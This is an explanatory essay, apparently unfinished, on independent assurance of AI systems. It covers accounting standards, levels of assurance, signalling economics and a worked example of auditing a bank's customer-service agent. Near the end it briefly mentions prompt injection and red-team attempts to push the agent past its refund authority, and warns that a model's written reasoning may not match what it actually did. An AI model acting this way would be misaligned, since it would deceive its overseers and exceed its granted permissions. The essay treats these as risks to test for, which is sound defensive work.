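# Independent assurance of AI systems: what it is meant to achieve and whether it changes outcomes

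## What is independent assurance of an AI system?

In independent assurance of an AI system, an outside party checks the system, or how an organisation manages it, against written criteria and reports a conclusion to people who intend to rely on the system. The practice comes from accounting. Investors cannot inspect a company's ledgers themselves, so an auditor does so and publishes an opinion. Buyers of AI are in much the same position because they seldom see how a supplier built a system, and many could not judge it if they did.

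A hypothetical software company sells a bank a customer-service agent, a program built on a large language model. The agent chats with the bank's customers, looks up their accounts and can issue small refunds without anyone's approval. The company tells the bank that the agent never shows one customer another customer's data and that it passes every report of fraud to a human. So far the bank has seen only a demonstration and a sales presentation, and it wants better evidence before it gives the agent access to real accounts.

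### Three parties and four elements

Accountants who provide assurance on subjects other than financial statements follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under it, every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the software company, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, or assurer, gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion. The intended users, here the bank, are the people the assurer expects to use the report. The software company can also be an intended user, but not the only one.

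IAASB allows management, the users, a legislature or somebody else to engage the assurer, and the software company would quite likely do the hiring. The intended users can belong to the responsible organisation. For example, a supervisory board may want assurance about what the executives have told it. Where an assurer cannot identify everyone who will read a report, the standard permits it to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with common interests. This could easily exclude the bank's customers, even though they will be talking to the agent and have a great deal at stake.

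Besides the three parties, an engagement has four elements:

- a subject matter, the thing that the assurer examines;
- criteria, the written standard for judging it;
- evidence;
- a conclusion, in a written report.

The standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, so "the agent is safe" would not qualify. Criteria have to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and precise enough that different assurers would reach reasonably consistent results. "The agent passes every report of an unauthorised payment to a human within two minutes" might qualify. Even among criteria that qualify, the choice can determine the result. In the IAASB's example, one person measures customer satisfaction by counting the complaints that a firm resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases over the following three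 months. A customer-service agent could do very well on the first measure and poorly on the second, so it helps readers to know who chose the measure.

The IAASB offers some rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is, though they have exceptions. What the assurer observes directly is more reliable than what someone else reports, and documents are usually more reliable than recollection. For example, watching the agent hand over a fraud report is stronger evidence than an engineer's statement that it does.

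An assurance engagement can be an attestation engagement or a direct engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the assurer measures the subject. For example, the software company might state that 99% of fraud reports reached a human last quarter, and the assurer judges whether that statement is free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence the users' decisions. In a direct engagement, the assurer measures the subject. The formal report an accountant issues under professional assurance standards is usually called an attestation report.

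### What it is not, quite

Several other kinds of work resemble assurance, and some of them feed into it.

Testing is the most familiar method. The company's engineers run thousands of scripted conversations through the agent and count the failures. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, described performance testing as assessment against quantitative requirements or benchmarks set in advance. The test results are evidence, and they become assurance only when an outside party judges whether the tests suit the criteria and draws a conclusion for someone else to rely on.

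The company may also have internal auditors, employees who check its procedures and report to management or the board. They can be rigorous, and their findings may be useful to an outside assurer, but they are not independent of the company whose claims the bank wants checked.

A regulator's inspection is a different kind of check, in which a banking supervisor, for example, might visit the bank and ask how it oversees the agent. CDEI treats such inspection as a type of compliance audit, one that a regulatory agency requires to check that an organisation obeys the law. The inspector serves the regulator's purposes, which may not match what a customer or investor wants to know.

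In certification, an independent body tests a product or a management system against a standard and publishes the finding that it passed, which is usually valid for a fixed period. This meets the definition of independent assurance, and CDEI lists it among assurance techniques. A certificate records a pass, often on a single page, while an attestation report normally describes the work behind its conclusion. Terminology varies even among certifiers. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports on a conference where Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) kept "testing" for products and "certification" for organisations, and said that BSI usually prefers "conformity assessment" to "assurance". An accreditation body, which in Britain is the UK Accreditation Service, checks the competence and impartiality of the certifiers.

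Advisory work differs from assurance because it is done for the client and gives outsiders no independent conclusion. Suppose the software company hires consultants to design its refund limits and prepare its paperwork for the bank. They may know as much as any assurer and write a long report, but they agree the scope with the company and write the report for it. To keep the distinction clear, IAASB says a practitioner who reports on work other than assurance should avoid the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" where they could mislead.

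An accountant can also carry out "agreed-upon procedures", which resemble assurance but don't provide a conclusion. The bank and the company might choose 300 test conversations, and the accountant would run them and report what happened. The bank would have to draw its own conclusion and decide whether 300 conversations were enough.

### How sure is the assurer?

An assurer can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assurer does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states that, in its opinion, the agent met the criteria. For limited assurance, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that it found nothing to suggest that the agent failed to meet the criteria.

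To provide reasonable assurance about the bank's agent, an assurer would probably sample real conversations, trace individual fraud reports to the employees who received them, and test the software that routes the reports. For limited assurance, the assurer might mostly interview the engineers and check whether the monthly totals seem plausible. Both levels use the same criteria and the same threshold for a material error.

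The IAASB does not put a number on either level, saying that assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". Limited assurance can range from just above the point where it adds something of consequence to just below reasonable assurance. Because this range is wide, the report has to summarize the procedures, and that summary is important to readers of a limited-assurance report. An assurer who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to relabel the job as limited.

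Reasonable assurance is still well short of certainty, because assurers test samples, rely on judgement and work with evidence that is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. They may also accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, which is sensible for invoices but perhaps less so for an AI developer's internal logs.

Some AI researchers have therefore drawn up their own scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organisation. At the top level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the first level is the peak of current practice and the upper two are not yet feasible. The levels do not correspond to reasonable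 and limited assurance, and a report could use both sets of terms without contradiction.

### Controls on paper and controls at work

Much assurance concerns controls, the procedures and technical safeguards meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. An assurer can assess whether a control's design is sound and, separately, whether the control worked.

Suppose the agent can refund up to £50, and software holds anything larger until an employee approves it. To assess the design, the assurer asks whether this arrangement would stop improper refunds if it ran exactly as described. It might not, because a customer could ask for four refunds of £49 in one conversation. The company therefore adds a daily cap, and the design now looks adequate. To find out whether the arrangement operated from January to June, the assurer has to sample the larger refunds, look for the approvals, and check whether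 anyone switched off the hold during a busy weekend in March. SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers give to business customers, cover either design at a single date or both design and operation over a period.

Buyers can miss this distinction because both kinds of report may mention the same control in nearly the same words. According to ICAEW, Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who sells algorithm assurance, said one question for AI assurance is whether the controls around a system are "appropriately designed" to mitigate its risks. The answer is useful, but even a yes would not cover what happened on the weekend in March.

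Even with evidence of operation, a conclusion about a process normally covers only the period of the engagement, and the assurer offers no view on whether the process will keep working. That may matter little for a payroll system, but AI systems change faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it and as people use it differently. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. If the software company moves its agent to a new underlying model on 1 July, the bank's report on January to June covers a product the bank no longer has.

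### What the conclusion is about

The subject matter can be almost anything an assurer can identify and measure consistently. For AI, it is usually one of four things.

| Subject matter | What a clean conclusion could tell the bank | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | The company's figure for fraud reports passed to a human is correct | Whether that figure is good enough |
| A management system | The company's policies, duties and reviews for AI meet a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | How this particular agent treats customers |
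| A set of controls | The refund hold and the limits on data access worked from January to June | Failures that no control was there to catch |
| The system's behaviour | The agent met the criteria in the conversations tested | Later versions, untested situations, and what the company does when something goes wrong |

A clean conclusion in one row is little evidence about the others, because a well-run company can still ship a poor agent, or ship one that tests well without having a plan for its failure. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error". They are mainly concerned with developers of leading models, where risk comes from the software, the hardware and the company's governance together, so evaluating a model on its own cannot establish whether the company is safe. The same reasoning applies to the bank's supplier and to the model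 its agent runs on, which another company trained. In their view, an audit of a business that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

Much of AI assurance assumes that managing a system well makes it likely to behave well. That may be true, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for examining both the process behind a system and its results, acknowledges that it has not shown that one causes the other. The paper calls the link a widely accepted premise and says that testing it would take long-running studies across several fields. Whether the premise holds bears directly on whether assurance changes outcomes, meaning how systems perform and whom they harm.

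It also matters what the company chooses to have assured. IAASB tells assurers to consider whether a narrow engagement leaves out more significant activities with less favourable results. Our supplier might order a report on the agent's English conversations when most of the problems occur in Polish ones. A system that behaves well in general tests may also behave badly at this bank. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told the ICAEW conference that nobody can evaluate a system without "absolute clarity about the exact use case".

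### From financial audit to "AI audit"

Finance has had more than 200 years to work out who needs assurance and how to supply it, according to Cankett. Accountants later applied the method to other subjects, including greenhouse gas statements, internal controls and compliance with the law, and ISAE 3000 is the general standard for this work. National bodies issued their own versions, such as XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3000 (Revised)* (2014) in New Zealand. ICAEW's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2021) dates the British version to July 2020 and describes it as voluntary for most engagements. Sustainability reporting now has its own standard. ISAE 3000 would still cover AI, because it remains in use for other non-financial subjects, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

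The UK government brought the model into AI policy with CDEI's roadmap of December 2021. CDEI took the elements of an engagement from accounting and listed techniques ranging from impact assessments, which try to anticipate harms that nobody can yet measure, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. It also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, since people may trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse one that does. CDEI's aim was "justified trust", in which people's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells AI governance software, says the roadmap drew on work he and colleagues did at University College London on auditing algorithms as seriously as accounts.

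Official usage of the term has since become looser than the accountants'. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance covers ways to measure, evaluate and communicate trustworthiness, and a developer can assure its own systems. Auditing is a relatively mature specialism within assurance, although the technical standards for AI systems and for those assuring them are still developing. According to Szpruch in 2025, AI assurance had no fixed definition.

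The term "AI audit" is, if anything, used even less consistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses it for any systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria set in advance, including evaluations by journalists and non-profits. For Brundage and colleagues, a frontier AI audit requires deep access to non-public information, which would exclude most journalism. Kim and colleagues distinguish audits, which look at results, mostly after release, and tend to be punitive, from assurance, which also looks at process and helps improve the system as it develops. They attribute this distinction to business accounting, but in IAASB's framework an audit of financial statements is itself an assurance engagement. Many accountants would also consider the continuing, constructive help they describe close to advisory work.

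The term "third-party" is also ambiguous. In most of this literature it means anyone outside the organisation, but Cen and Alur use it only for auditors the organisation did not hire, and call the hired ones "external". If the software company advertises a "third-party audit" of its agent in a brochure, the bank cannot tell from that phrase whether the company chose the auditor or whether the auditor reached any formal conclusion.

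## How is it meant to build trust with customers, staff, boards and investors?

The company that sells the customer-service agent knows, or could find out, how often the agent loses a report of fraud, but the bank can't, at least before it buys. In theory, this gap in knowledge hurts honest suppliers as well as buyers, and an outsider both sides trust can narrow it.

### Why good suppliers need it too

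Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated the problem with used cars, where lemons are the bad ones. Owners know whether their car is good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

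In his example, converted to pounds, cars are worth between £0 and £2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and 50% more to a buyer. At a price of £1,000, only people who value their car at £1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and £750 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay £1,000. At £600, the cars still on offer are worth an average of £450 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

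Something similar could happen to suppliers of AI agents. A careless supplier can make the same claims as one that pays for testing and for people to handle difficult cases, while spending much less. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for bodies that evaluate, audit or insure AI, expect this to happen among developers of the most capable models unless outsiders can check which developers are careful.

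The comparison between AI and cars is imperfect. A car's owner learns its faults by driving it, but an AI supplier may not know its own product's faults, so an audit can reveal faults that neither the supplier nor the buyer knew about. Some faults also stay hidden from the buyer after the sale. The bank will notice if the agent crashes, but it may never learn that the agent mistook a fraud report for a billing question.

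Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. A guarantee might suit the bank better than any report: the supplier could agree to pay for every fraud report the agent loses. That works only if the supplier can afford to pay and somebody can count the losses. A certificate helps only if people believe the certifier. In Akerlof's example, a diploma from a school with a poor reputation does little for a talented student.

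In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small lemon market to test the effects of partial information. Their 330 participants each made 30 judgements about skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews, and could hand any judgement to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, the lemons, 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

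The scores didn't make people delegate more often, but they led people to choose better systems. Participants who saw the scores earned more when three or six of the ten systems were lemons. When nine were lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, because three of the four systems with a high score were lemons.

### When is a pass worth anything?

A report narrows the gap only if it is harder for weak suppliers to get than for sound ones. Economists call such a report a signal. Suppose that the bank's contract is worth £200,000 to a supplier and that a thorough examination costs £40,000. A supplier whose agent already works will pay for the examination. A supplier with a bad agent would also have to spend £300,000 on repairs, which is more than the contract is worth, so it doesn't apply. The bank can therefore infer from a report that the agent probably works. But if the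 assurer only reads the supplier's written policies, the supplier with the bad agent can get a report by paying £40,000 and writing suitable policies, without repairing the agent. Both suppliers then buy reports, and the bank can't use them to tell which agent works.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Seeing a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if

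P(seal | sound) > P(seal | unsound),

that is, if sound sellers get the seal more often than unsound ones do. How much more often matters a great deal. Take 1,000 agents on the market, of which 200 have a serious defect, and assume that the audit always passes a sound one.

| | Audit catches 90% of defects | Audit catches 30% of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defective agents that fail | 180 | 60 |
| Defective agents that pass | 20 | 140 |
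| Sound agents that pass | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that an agent with a pass is defective | 20 in 820, about 2.4% | 140 in 940, about 15% |

Before any audit, the chance of a defect was 20%. The strict audit cuts it by a factor of eight, while the lax one barely moves it, and the supplier can put the same badge on its website either way. In general, if *d* is the share of agents with a defect and *c* is the share of defects that the audit catches, the chance that an agent with a pass is defective is

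*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)].

The risk that an agent is defective despite passing depends on how common defects are in the market as well as on the audit. If half of all agents were defective, 9% of those that passed the strict audit would be defective, compared with 41% of those that passed the lax one. The assumption that sound agents always pass matters less to the bank. If the strict audit wrongly failed one sound agent in ten, the bank's risk would rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%, but 80 honest suppliers would have their sound agents rejected.

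The bank would therefore like to know *c*, but an ordinary assurance report won't contain it, since assurers don't put a number on their confidence. One could estimate *c* by planting known defects in a system and counting how many the auditors find. The pass rate is a poor substitute, because a high one might mean that the audit is lax, that weak suppliers don't apply, or that applicants fix their agents before the assurer arrives.

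### Trust and deserved trust

The supplier would be content with any trust, but the bank needs what CDEI called "justified trust". The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to the people who give it only when they place it well, and that audits which encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. She saw little use in polls about how far the public trusts doctors or journalists, because they record attitudes and provide no evidence of who deserves trust. People misplace both trust and distrust. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than measles.

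Computer scientists have tried to define trust more exactly. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep to a "contract", meaning a specific expectation in a specific context. The bank might trust the agent to pass on fraud reports in English but not those in Polish. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and researchers usually test this by making a system better or worse and checking whether people rely on it more or less accordingly.

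The same test applies to an assurance report. If the agent had been much worse, would the assurer have reached a different conclusion, and would the bank have changed its mind? If the bank would have signed anyway because it recognised the accounting firm's logo, its trust may have been correct, but only by luck.

People may also trust an AI system too little, even when they have good information about it. Erlei and colleagues gave one group full information in the market with nine lemons, so participants knew for certain which system was good. They still let it make only 57.7% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time and most people would have done worse alone. Perhaps they overrated their own judgement or liked to decide for themselves. A company that buys assurance so that everyone will use its AI could be disappointed, even if the report is excellent.

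According to O'Neill, audit can help people with less expertise decide whom to trust, and it can discipline those being audited, because managers know that a bad result will hurt them. Brundage and colleagues hope for the same discipline in AI, because a company that expects outsiders to examine its safeguards may invest in them earlier. Outsiders are also better placed to resist the commercial pressure that can push an internal safety team to sign off in time for a launch.

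But a target can also distort the work it measures, as O'Neill thought had happened with exam results in schools. If the criterion requires a human to receive every fraud report within two minutes, a manager under pressure might have staff open each case at once and leave it unread until the afternoon. She also pointed out that public trust had generally declined over the decades in which institutions had to account for themselves more and more. One explanation she offered is that much of the resulting information is useful only to experts. If so, a report could change managers' behaviour without building trust, and customers, staff, boards and investors need rather different reports.

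### Customers

The bank has to decide whether to buy the agent, on what terms, and how much to let it do. A useful report would identify the version and languages the assurer tested, describe the tests, list the failures, and state which controls the bank must run itself. With this information, the bank might allow the agent to look up accounts but not to issue refunds.

A shared report could also save money, because without one every bank has to examine the agent itself, and small banks may not employ anyone who can. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for leading AI models, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) predicts that third-party checks of suppliers' claims will help buyers with procurement.

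Some customers and suppliers already pay for outside checks. ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025) reports that Unilever went from about 50 AI systems to hundreds in two years. Unilever rates any tool that could damage its reputation, safety or finances as red until its assurance process justifies amber or green. It also brings in Holistic AI, a governance software company, for an impartial view of whether its systems work and treat people fairly. MindBridge, which sells AI to auditors, has Holistic AI assess its algorithms every year. MindBridge's chief technology officer, Rachel Kirkham, said that some clients lacked the experience to understand what its tools were doing, a problem very similar to the one Akerlof described.

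Both cases are real decisions by companies with money at stake, so they are better evidence than a survey of intentions. However, an accountancy body picked them for a conference on assurance, and neither involves a formal accountant's report. PwC's sales page *Building trust in your AI systems* is fairly cautious about demand. It says companies that sell AI to large buyers "may find" that assurance supports trust.

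The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that doesn't sell audits, found more doubt when it interviewed people who work in AI assurance. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, an article on the institute's July 2025 study, reputation and customer trust might lead some companies to adopt assurance voluntarily, but the interviewees thought this incentive wasn't enough without regulation and legal liability. Their pessimism about voluntary demand is more believable because they would gain from a bigger market, although they would also gain from a law that makes audits compulsory.

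### Staff

Employees have less choice than customers. The bank's call-centre workers will have to take over cases from the agent and need to know when its summary of a conversation is likely to be wrong. The supplier might also sell the bank an add-on that listens to the workers' own calls and scores them. The workers would then have to decide whether to accept the score, challenge it, or resist the system altogether.

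*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of call centres in UK telecoms and finance. Of the respondents, 81.3% face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotion in a call. Workers could not see the scoring criteria, described unexplained drops in their scores, and feared that the software would penalise their tone or accent. Union representatives said that the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative where they could challenge a score and managers could correct the software's mistakes.

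A useful report for these workers would explain the scoring criteria in plain language, compare error rates across accents, and say how often managers overturn a score and how many challenges succeed. Few employees would read a long technical document, so the obvious recipient is a union or works council, an elected body that represents employees in countries such as Germany. The assurer would have to count that body among the intended users from the start, because the intended users affect which criteria the assurer uses. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. If staff were complaining about those problems, a clean report on privacy would be accurate but would not address their complaints.

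Evidence of what staff want comes mostly from unions and campaigners:

- In a US union poll of 1,588 people, which Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* describes, over 90% supported human oversight of employment decisions. Many considered unions more trustworthy on AI and jobs than employers or technology companies.
- Organise (2025), a British platform for workers, ran two surveys of 2,000 respondents each. Workers complained that employers brought in AI tools without explanation and used them to judge productivity unfairly.
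- In a poll for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, half of the public agreed that workers and unions should have an equal say with business on AI, according to HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds*.
- The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, polled over 2,000 people. It found that 63% would trust AI to inform important decisions at work and 1% would trust it to make them.

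Unions have their own interests here, as auditors do, but the results consistently suggest that people want a human to check AI systems and want some say in how employers use them. The results don't establish that people also want an outside assurer. Aegis the Union's *AI Starts with Workers*, a 2026 campaign in the British finance sector, asks employers to give staff a voice in how they introduce AI, and the TUC's *Call for evidence* (2026) asks for union involvement in governing AI and stronger bargaining rights over its adoption.

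Consultation may do more for staff than an assurance report would. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an experiment by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved productivity gains without an auditor. Three firms is a small sample, but the result concerns the jobs themselves as well as how people felt about them. An assurance report might help staff most if their representatives can use it in such negotiations, where they would otherwise have only the employer's account of the software.

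### Boards

The bank's directors have to decide whether to approve the agent and whether they can believe what their executives say about it. They seldom see the system themselves and instead get a slide or two from a manager who wants the project to go ahead.

Boards need more detail than outsiders do, including findings the company would not advertise, such as overdue repairs, management's disagreements with the assurer, and AI systems that nobody examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to boards and executives and publish shorter or redacted versions for everyone else. They also see outside auditors as a guard against groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

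Directors may also worry about their own liability. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, courts can hold directors personally liable if they fail in bad faith to oversee serious risks, although such claims rarely succeed. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying the most capable AI, so a company may make a sensible decision today and face a negligence claim after something goes wrong. A credible audit would at least document that the company followed a recognised practice at the time. But if the assurer warned the directors about the refund limits and they did nothing, the report would become evidence against them.

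As for demand, PwC says boards "are beginning to ask" how companies govern and test their AI, but gives no figures. In the magazine of ACCA, another accountancy body, the journalist Jo Riches quotes ACCA's head of policy development, Narayanan Vaidyanathan, as saying "There isn't anyone in the ecosystem who doesn't want this". He had just worked on a policy paper with EY, which advises on AI and audits companies. Both organisations talk to a lot of clients and may well be right, but neither is disinterested, and people who want more trust may not be willing to pay for an audit.

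### Investors

An investor in the bank's supplier faces two risks. The agent may expose the company to losses that don't yet show in the accounts, or it may be much less impressive than the company says, an exaggeration known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false statements about their use of AI.

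The supplier might tell shareholders that its agent resolves 80% of customers' queries without a human. An ordinary financial audit would not include an opinion on that figure. An assurer could check it, but would first have to establish what "resolves" means, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat might count as a success. Investors would also want to know about serious incidents, how much the company depends on a single third-party model, and how much revenue comes from the product.

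In Corporate Board Member's *Building Trust In AI*, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, counted 72% of S&P 500 companies discussing AI in annual reports filed in 2024, often as a risk. The Center argues that auditors can help close gaps in trust. The count is evidence of how much companies disclose, but it doesn't show whether investors would pay more for a company with an assurance report or ask for one before they buy.

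Insurers might be more demanding readers, since they lose money directly when they misjudge a risk. Some don't cover harm from AI at all because they can't estimate it. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply the missing data. They point to a proposed standard from the AI Underwriting Company, where two of them work. Under it, insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

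### From a report to a result

Giving all four audiences the reports they need won't by itself reduce harm to the bank's customers. An audit affects outcomes only if five steps all work, and the agent's trouble with Polish shows how each might fail.

1. The assurer finds the problem. It has to test conversations in Polish and spot that the agent takes some fraud reports for billing questions.
2. The assurer reports it truthfully, although the supplier is paying and would prefer softer wording.
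3. Somebody with power over the agent notices. A line in an appendix that only a junior buyer opens is not enough.
4. That person acts. The supplier repairs the agent, or the bank refuses to switch it on.
5. Harm falls. The repair has to work with real customers, and it must not simply move them into a queue where they wait 40 minutes while the thief empties the account.

If each of the five links in this chain held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the audit would reduce harm in only about a third of the cases where there was a defect (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In the market of 1,000 agents, that is about 66 of the 200 defective ones. The numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor can be good at finding problems and still reduce harm only modestly. Trust can rise as soon as the supplier publishes a pass, even if none of these links holds.

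An audit can also help without finding anything, if it prompts the supplier to repair the agent beforehand. But the supplier has little reason to do so if it expects that nobody will look hard or that nobody will read the report.

### Who chooses to be audited?

The main obstacle to measuring what audits achieve is the selection effect. Companies that volunteer for assurance may already differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Suppose 4% of agents with an assurance report cause a serious incident within a year, against 10% of agents without one. The suppliers that volunteered may have had more money, bigger testing teams and less to hide, and their rate might have been 4% even without assurance.

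Untrustworthy organisations can also be more likely than others to carry a trust seal. Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of the time, among roughly half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, had tested the sites for spam, unwanted software and other nuisances. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of those without. The gap remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at more complex sites. Dubious sites had the most to gain from the seal and could get it easily, because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Only three of the 287 sites with a stricter seal from BBBOnLine were untrustworthy, although that number is too small to prove much.

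Edelman's findings don't show that the TRUSTe seal made websites worse. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or pages first. TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right. If the sites that applied would have had a failure rate of 8% without certification, then certification improved them a good deal but still left them worse than the average site. They also used different criteria, because TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict how many emails a site could send or what software it offered.

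Comparing a company's incidents before and after an audit doesn't reliably show whether the audit helped, because companies often order one after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. A fairer test would start with suppliers that all want an audit, audit a randomly chosen half this year and the rest next year, and compare the two groups' incidents in the meantime. Where a law requires audits only above a certain company size, researchers can compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it.

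Even then, someone has to count incidents the same way for audited and unaudited suppliers. A supplier that has just been audited may keep better records, and so report more lost fraud cases than a rival that doesn't look for them.

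## How is an assurance engagement on an AI system carried out?

Suppose the software company pays an accounting firm to examine its customer-service agent from January to June and report to banks considering buying it. The firm agrees to give reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard. Certifiers and specialist AI testers take many of the same steps, though some omit steps that matter to a bank. All figures for the agent are invented.

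### Before the work starts

The firm first decides whether it can take the job. It searches its client records and asks each member of the team to declare any shares in the company or relatives who work there. If the firm's own consultants designed the agent's refund limits last year, it would be judging its own work and should probably turn the job down. The firm also needs somebody who can test a language model. Accountants can hire a specialist for this, but they remain responsible for the conclusion.

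The IAASB also expects the firm to consider in advance whether it can get the evidence it needs. If the company offers its policies and a demonstration but won't hand over its logs, the firm has to negotiate or decline the engagement. Once they agree, both sides sign a letter setting out the terms, including the period and the level of assurance.

They also have to agree on the scope, and "the agent" is too loose a description. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* treats an agent as a whole system that can include the model version, standing instructions, data sources, software tools, permissions, memory and the points where a human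 has to approve something. The assurance firm therefore asks for a copy of the live configuration and records which version it examined. The company whose agent is being examined would like to leave out Polish, but the firm objects because most complaints come from Polish speakers, and the company agrees to include it.

They settle on these criteria:

- At least 99.5% of reports of unauthorised payments reach a human within two minutes, in each language.
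- The agent never shows a customer another customer's data.
- No refund above £50 goes out without an employee's approval.

Payment records make the refund rule easy to check. The rule about data is harder, because a leak can look like an ordinary reply.

### Risks and controls

The firm then works out how the agent could fail each criterion badly enough to matter to a bank. It interviews engineers and call handlers, reads the incident log and the complaints, and follows a few conversations from start to finish. It learns that the agent sometimes mistakes Polish fraud reports for billing questions and that a dozen engineers can switch off the hold on large refunds. Somebody might also trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The firm plans most of its work around these weak points and spends little time checking whether the agent gives the right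 opening hours.

To check the design of the refund hold, the firm reads the settings and watches the software block a £60 refund. To check whether the hold worked for six months, the firm takes a full list of refunds from the payment system, in case the agent's own log is incomplete. The list shows 1,840 refunds above £50. The firm picks 60 of them at random and looks for an approval for each. Two have no approval, and both date from the same weekend in March.

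The firm reconstructs what the agent did from records of messages, tool calls and approvals. Many models also write out their reasoning, but AIUC warns that this text may not reflect the steps the model actually took, and would treat it as an unverified explanation.

### Testing an agent that varies its answers

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, unlike a payroll program, which normally gives the same result for the same hours. If the model mishandles a certain message one time in 20, a tester who sends it once has a 5% chance of seeing the failure. Sending it ten times raises the chance to about 40%, and reaching 95% takes 59 attempts.

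The firm also has to work out how many different fraud reports to try. If the agent fails at a rate *f* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests show no failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1%. The criterion allows only 0.5%, so the firm needs about 600 tests without a failure in each language.

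In May the firm sends 600 English and 600 Polish fraud reports to a copy of the live agent. The agent handles all the English ones correctly but misses 27 of the Polish ones, or 4.5%. These results apply to real customers only if the test messages resemble what customers send, and somebody who has just lost £3,000 may write less clearly than a tester. The firm therefore samples real conversations too. It has to include conversations that the agent filed as something else, because a sample of only the fraud reports that reached a human would contain none that the agent missed.

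The results of hostile tests have to be interpreted differently. If a tester talks the agent into an improper refund even once, that proves a weakness. But a hundred failed attempts don't establish how often the agent would fail, because the next attacker may be more skilled.

AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. For evidence about controls, the assessor examines the list of permitted tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls, then tests the agent by trying to make it exceed its authority. The report records the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk, and the financial institution decides whether to accept that risk.

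### From exceptions to a report

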